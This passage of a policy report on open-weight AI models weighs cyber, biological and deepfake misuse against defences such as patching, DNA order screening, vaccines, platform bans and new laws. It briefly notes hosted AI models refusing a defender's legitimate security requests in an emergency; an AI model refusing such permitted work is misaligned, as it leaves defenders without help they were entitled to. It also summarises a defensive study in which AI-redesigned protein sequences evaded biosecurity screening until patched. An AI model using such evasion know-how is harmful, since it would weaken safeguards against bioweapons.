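Hugging Face also had engineers who could run a very large model on short notice. Smaller organisations may be able to use smaller models. According to jyn's *a year to fix security*, a version called GLM-5.3-flash runs at about 20 tokens a second on a graphics processor that costs roughly $6,000. Both small businesses and small-time criminals could afford that.

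Security companies say GLM-5.2 can help both defenders and attackers. Axios reports that Graphistry recommends it for security work, and that it is the first open-weight model the company has considered close enough to the frontier. In the same article, Travis Lanham of Armadin warns that the model can help intruders adapt an attack to the system they have entered. Z.ai says its models have found more than 1,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, which is useful to the projects that fix them.

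A defender who finds a flaw has to repair it, distribute the repair and get people to install it, whereas an attacker needs only one system without the repair. Open weights are therefore likely to help organisations with skilled staff and fast updates most, and to do the most harm to those with neither.

People who rely on equipment that nobody updates are the worst placed, such as a clinic with an old scanner or a family whose internet router is no longer supported by its maker. A model that finds flaws in such a device is of little use to its owner if no one will fix them. The owner can still disconnect the device from the internet, replace it or back up anything it could damage. These measures are old, but they work whichever model an attacker uses, and the owner doesn't need to know which flaws the device has.

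### Whether closed models can always stay ahead

If closed models are always some months ahead of open ones, defenders might be able to use the newest closed model against attacks that use older models. Governments would then have less reason to worry about open weights. Bernardi and colleagues suggest this could work for software if frontier models find and repair flaws faster than public models can exploit them. Toner thinks it "can work to some extent in some cases" and treats it as one use of the adaptation buffer.

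The claim is most plausible for new code. Mozilla plans to have AI check each change as programmers add it to Firefox. If a closed model finds a mistake at that stage, no user receives the flawed version, and an attacker can learn nothing from the fix. Because the check happens before release, a lasting lead of even a few months could be valuable.

It is weaker for code already in use. Since the spring, Mozilla had been searching Firefox for flaws with Mythos Preview, which scored slightly above GLM-5.3 at building exploits in Anthropic's tests. Epoch AI's researchers still got GLM-5.3 through Firefox's defences six times in the autumn. They succeeded partly because of the patch gap, which a better model for finding flaws can't close, and partly because of a flaw that Mozilla's searches had evidently missed. Mozilla had said in the spring that it had not found every bug and was concentrating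 on particular areas of the code.

Many defenders also can't use the newest closed model. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview and its successor to a small group of organisations. On August 21, a week before anyone could download GLM-5.3, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced wider access through the company's security product, with access through partners' tools to follow. It also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. Even defenders with access may find that the model refuses their requests in an emergency, as Hugging Face did with the hosted models it tried.

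A stronger model would help defenders much less with machines that are slow to update. It might detect an intruder sooner or write a correct fix within minutes. But if a hospital can't install the fix until its next scheduled maintenance, an attacker with last year's open-weight model can exploit the flaw until then.

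## Defences against biological misuse and fabricated sexual images

Defenders against biological misuse and fabricated sexual images have to work on things such as the materials an attacker must buy, the websites where harmful files spread, and the help victims can get afterwards, because no software update can protect a person against a new virus or stop an image generator from copying someone's face.

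### Why DNA orders are a point of control

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs physical materials, and the companies that sell them can refuse. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and published by the American think tank IFP, argues that the best material to control is synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from specialist companies. The paper assessed more than 200 other possible points of control, from pipettes to safety cabinets. Many of these inputs matter for only a few pathogens, and a supplier can't tell from an order for pipettes what the buyer plans to do. But almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic involves synthetic DNA, and suppliers can see from each order who is buying and what sequence they want.

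To screen an order, the company uses software to compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Free software can already do the comparison. Checking a customer costs about $14 when a person does it and about $1.18 with AI assistance, on an order that typically costs $70 to $210.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't weaken these checks, but the checks don't cover every route to biological misuse. Someone who already has a live pathogen doesn't need to build one, and IFP considers stocks of live pathogens about as important to secure as synthetic DNA.

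### How much partial screening achieves

About 200 companies make gene-length DNA. A third are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union. Many of the largest, including China's BGI, belong to a consortium whose members have screened orders voluntarily for more than a decade. Other companies screen badly or not at all. IFP's authors once ordered a short fragment of a dangerous virus's genome, and the supplier sent it to their shared office without asking any questions. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers would ship hazardous sequences. Other researchers disputed its methods, but IFP reports that several unpublished tests, including one its authors worked on, also found screening inadequate.

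It might seem that one careless supplier makes all the others' checks useless. IFP's authors disagree, because a buyer who can't tell which companies screen takes a risk with every order. Their model follows a buyer who may give up, be caught or try again. A much simpler version shows how this works. Let s be the chance that a supplier blocks a dangerous order, which is the share of suppliers that screen multiplied by the share of dangerous orders they recognise. Let r be the chance that a blocked order leads the police to the buyer. A buyer who picks suppliers at random and never gives up eventually succeeds with probability:

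(1 − s) / (1 − s(1 − r))

Suppose screeners recognise 90% of dangerous orders and half of all blocked orders lead to an arrest.

| Share of suppliers that screen | Chance that the buyer eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

The first few suppliers to screen orders achieve little, and each additional one achieves more than the one before. IFP's fuller model shows the same pattern, with rapid improvement once more than 50% to 60% of suppliers screen, and IFP sets a target of over 80%. The result also depends on whether blocked orders lead to arrests. If none did, a persistent buyer would eventually succeed at any level of coverage in the table. A buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen would also succeed at any coverage below 100%.

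IFP supports its case with the example of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The example is encouraging, but the comparison is loose because a car thief steals many times and will eventually pick a car with a transmitter, while a person planning a biological attack may need only one successful purchase.

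### What the law requires in 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening that will take full effect in October 2027. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative explains the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

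The previous policy, from 2024, let suppliers vouch for their own screening. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and try to trick the suppliers. Screeners will also report flagged orders directly to the authorities, which should raise the chance that a blocked buyer gets caught. The new policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory. New machines must not run any job that an approved screener hasn't authorised.

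The policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier that sells only to private customers has no obligation to screen.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports three specialists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make misuse harder, but worried that it exempts very short sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rule for benchtop machines applies only to new ones, and that scientists can alter a pathogen in many ways without building its DNA from scratch.

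The American policy is also in tension with IFP's reasoning. Researchers can obey the policy only if they can find out which suppliers are certified, but IFP warns against publishing lists of suppliers that screen, because criminals could use them to work out which suppliers don't. A law that covered every supplier would remove this problem within the United States. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan bill from January, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill and apply the result to every supplier, whoever its customers are.

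Other governments are no further along. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that the UK has only voluntary guidance and that a New Zealand bill has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms. The EU is considering a mandate that it may adopt in 2027, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. China has no national screening policy.

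Even if China, the United States and the EU all required screening, their rules would cover only about 70% of gene-length suppliers, short of IFP's target. The rest would have to come from voluntary screening or commercial pressure. Mehta and Hopkins expect considerable commercial pressure because American buyers make 30% to 40% of the world's purchases. IFP knows of a German supplier that adopted better screening after the 2024 policy because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

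### A gap that the screeners could repair

Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats, so it may miss unfamiliar ones. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign dangerous proteins on a computer so that their sequences looked different. They tested the redesigned sequences on screening software with four DNA synthesis companies, in an effort called *The Paraphrase Project*, and thousands went undetected.

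The researchers and the software makers then wrote and distributed patches. In a second trial, the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to Donlon, who covered the study for the engineering site GlobalSpec. The remaining 3% is hard to interpret, because nobody made the proteins and many might not have worked. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues used harmless proteins to study whether such redesigns work in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. According to IFP, the laboratory evidence so far shows that a few proteins redesigned this way did not reliably keep their function. IFP therefore considers suppliers that don't screen a more urgent problem than sequences disguised using AI, though it doesn't expect that to last.

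A developer can't make this kind of repair after publishing a model's weights. The AI tools that disguised the sequences stayed as capable as before, but the screeners could improve their own software, and they will probably have to do so repeatedly. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* counts only 63 pathogens and toxins on the main American list of regulated agents, and about 150 items when export controls are included. Such a list offers little protection against an organism nobody has seen before, so some companies are trying to predict what a sequence would do instead of checking what it resembles.

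### Detection, respirators and vaccines

If an attacker gets past these controls, the next defence is to notice the outbreak early. Doctors often discover a new disease when several patients have an illness they can't explain. Laboratories can sometimes find it sooner by sequencing genetic material in sewage or in samples from air travellers. If infections double every five days, noticing an outbreak two weeks earlier means the response begins with about one-seventh as many cases.

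These systems are patchy. Harvard's Belfer Center calls American outbreak detection "too reactive". According to *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026), US border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

Respirators are useful at this stage because they filter out airborne particles regardless of the pathogen they carry. Governments and employers can buy them years before an attack, and people can wear them before anyone has identified the disease. But a respirator protects only someone who has one and wears it properly. In early 2020, hospitals in several rich countries ran short of respirators within weeks.

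Vaccines usually take a long time to reach the public, and design is the quickest part. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days. The first authorised vaccines reached the public that December, after months of trials and preparation for manufacturing. Low-income countries then waited more than two years for adequate coverage, according to IFP, even though this was the fastest vaccine rollout in history.

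The international vaccine coalition CEPI wants to be able to have a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a pathogen. That would be a great improvement, but an unchecked outbreak that doubled every five days would grow about a millionfold in that time. People would still need respirators, isolation and treatment until the vaccine arrived.

### Whether attack is faster than defence

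Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has doubts about open weights partly because of this delay. He fears that an attacker with a capable model could work quickly and with widely available materials. Defence would take years even "in the best case", as with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. In an earlier essay, quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, he explains that pathogens "spread rapidly on their own", whereas people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment.

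If he is right, giving everyone the same model won't balance attack and defence. An attacker needs to succeed only once, but defenders have to reach billions of people, and a model can't do most of that work.

Critics of this argument doubt that many people would try. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, who runs a nonprofit concerned with humanity's long-term survival, as saying that "most people don't want to do terrorism". Those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. This explains why such attacks have been rare, but it is less reassuring about the future if, as Amodei fears, AI supplies the missing expertise.

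In a trial that Sentinel Bio helped fund, 153 people new to biology spent eight weeks doing laboratory work, some with language models and some without. The models, from mid-2025, gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks involved in making a virus, but people who had them did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. Good answers to biology questions did not readily turn novices into competent laboratory workers in 2025. The trial can't show what the far stronger models of late 2026 would do, and IFP expects later trials to find a larger effect.

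*Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that defensive uses of AI deserve at least as much attention as the threat. AI already makes customer checks cheaper, and it could help design treatments or detect an unusual genetic sequence in sewage. It will help less with slow steps, such as testing a vaccine on people and distributing it.

Amodei's argument is convincing about an outbreak that has already begun. It is weaker as a claim about defence in general, because it assumes that an attacker can easily get the materials, and screening is meant to make them hard to get. Governments can also build up screening, detection and stocks of respirators without knowing which pathogen an attacker will choose, so these are good uses of the time before open-weight models gain a new ability. That time may be too short, because the US screening policy needs eleven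 months to take full effect, while open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about three to seven months.

### What followed the open image models of 2022

Making fabricated sexual images requires no special material. A user needs only an ordinary computer and a small set of photographs to make an adapter file that lets Stable Diffusion, the open image model from 2022, depict a particular person.

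*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted these files on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. It found 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity", which people had downloaded 14.9 million times. The first appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai opened, and by December 2024 users were adding almost 2,400 a month. Not all of the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

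The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and a newer model, Flux. They identified 2,083 that imitated real people, 96% of whom were women. None of the descriptions mentioned that the person had agreed to be imitated.

These figures count models, not sexual images. Only a small minority of the celebrity variants had openly sexual tags such as "nude", though 14.5% were tagged "sexy". Uploaders had reason to hide a sexual purpose, since Civitai already banned sexual depictions of real people. The figures also exclude privately shared models. One variant can produce any number of images, so the number of victims and images could be far larger or smaller than the number of downloads.

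The release of Flux in August 2024 suggests that a better or more convenient model can increase misuse even when similar models are already public and can't be withdrawn. Stable Diffusion had been available for two years, yet uploads of model variants imitating celebrities rose sharply that month. By December, 44% of the Flux adapters uploaded to Civitai imitated real people. Some of those users would otherwise have made Stable Diffusion variants, so the increase can't all be due to Flux.

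Fabricated sexual images of children are a separate and worse problem. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. It put 65% of them in the most severe category in UK law. Its analysts see only part of what circulates, and the totals aren't broken down by whether the model was open-weight or closed, but better detection alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

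### Payment firms, removal duties and new offences

Civitai's written rules had done little to protect adults, but its rules protecting children were enforced more strictly and worked better. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for making photorealistic images of minors. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery and was removing another five to ten models a month. Strict enforcement can evidently keep a category of model off a hosting site.

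The site did not try to restrict models of real adults until payment companies threatened its income. In response, it banned models of real people in May 2025, but it lost its card processor that month anyway. Payment firms are effective at forcing such changes because a large site needs to charge its users, and the firms can act without a new law or a court order. They can also be heavy-handed, since nobody elected them and a site that loses its card payments may have no quick way to appeal.

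The ban closed the largest public collection of such models. Users then moved at least 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where Hawkins and colleagues had found only 197 in their sample a few months earlier. Those 5,000 are equivalent to about 15% of the celebrity variants on Civitai, so the ban probably made most of these models harder to find. Nobody appears to have measured whether people made fewer images as a result.

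The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, regulates images instead of models. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that don't.

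For victims, a legal duty to remove images within 48 hours of a request is an improvement on asking a website for a favour. But the victim has to find the image first, and many people can see and save it before the deadline. Each new picture from the same model needs a new request because it isn't an identical copy. The duty doesn't apply to the model itself. No published figures yet show how often platforms meet the deadline or whether the law has reduced the number of fakes.

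British legislation goes further, targeting the creation of these images and some of the tools used to make them. The Online Safety Act covered sharing the images but not making them, which drew criticism. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then made it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced the same year, set out an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse material, with up to five years in prison.

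That offence is aimed at people who adapt a model for abuse, and a developer that publishes a general-purpose image model would not normally commit it. The offence gives the police a reason to act before they find any images, and gives hosting sites a clear reason to remove the adapted models. An offender who downloads one privately is still hard to detect.

In November 2025 the government also proposed letting approved organisations test whether a model can produce child abuse imagery. Developers had found this legally risky, because any such image a test produces is illegal. For open-weight models, the proposal could matter more than the new offences, since it would let testers find the problem before the developer releases the weights.

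### How much harm the defences leave

| Defence | What it acts on | Position in December 2026 | Evidence of less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | A physical input | Voluntary in most countries; US rules for federally funded buyers are being phased in | Tests show what it catches, but nobody can count prevented attacks |
| Outbreak detection | The spread of a disease | Partial | Helps with natural outbreaks; untested against an engineered pandemic |
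| Respirators and vaccines | People at risk of infection | In use, but slow to reach everyone | Strong for natural diseases; depends on supply in an attack |
| Bans on models of real people | Distribution of models | In force on Civitai; Hugging Face relies more on complaints | Fewer models in the main public collection; effect on images unknown |
| The Take It Down Act | Distribution of images and victims' remedies | Removal duty in force since May 2026 | No measured reduction |
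| UK offences | People who make images or abuse tools | Creating fake intimate images of adults is a crime | No measured reduction |

Defenders against biological misuse have an advantage because attackers must handle physical materials. IFP reports no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. We can't credit this to screening DNA orders, because there were no such cases when screening was weaker either. The best available figures on the benefits of screening are forecasts, such as a British estimate that mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 it costs, mainly by making a pandemic less likely.

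Fabricated sexual images are already causing harm, and the defences against them mostly begin after someone has made the picture. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Faster removal may spare a victim much of the humiliation, but classmates who have already seen the image will still remember it.

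Imperfect defences are also more useful against fabricated images than against biological attacks. Preventing nine out of ten fabricated images would spare most of the victims, but stopping nine out of ten biological attackers could still leave one who starts a pandemic. Detection, respirators and vaccines are therefore needed even where screening is good.
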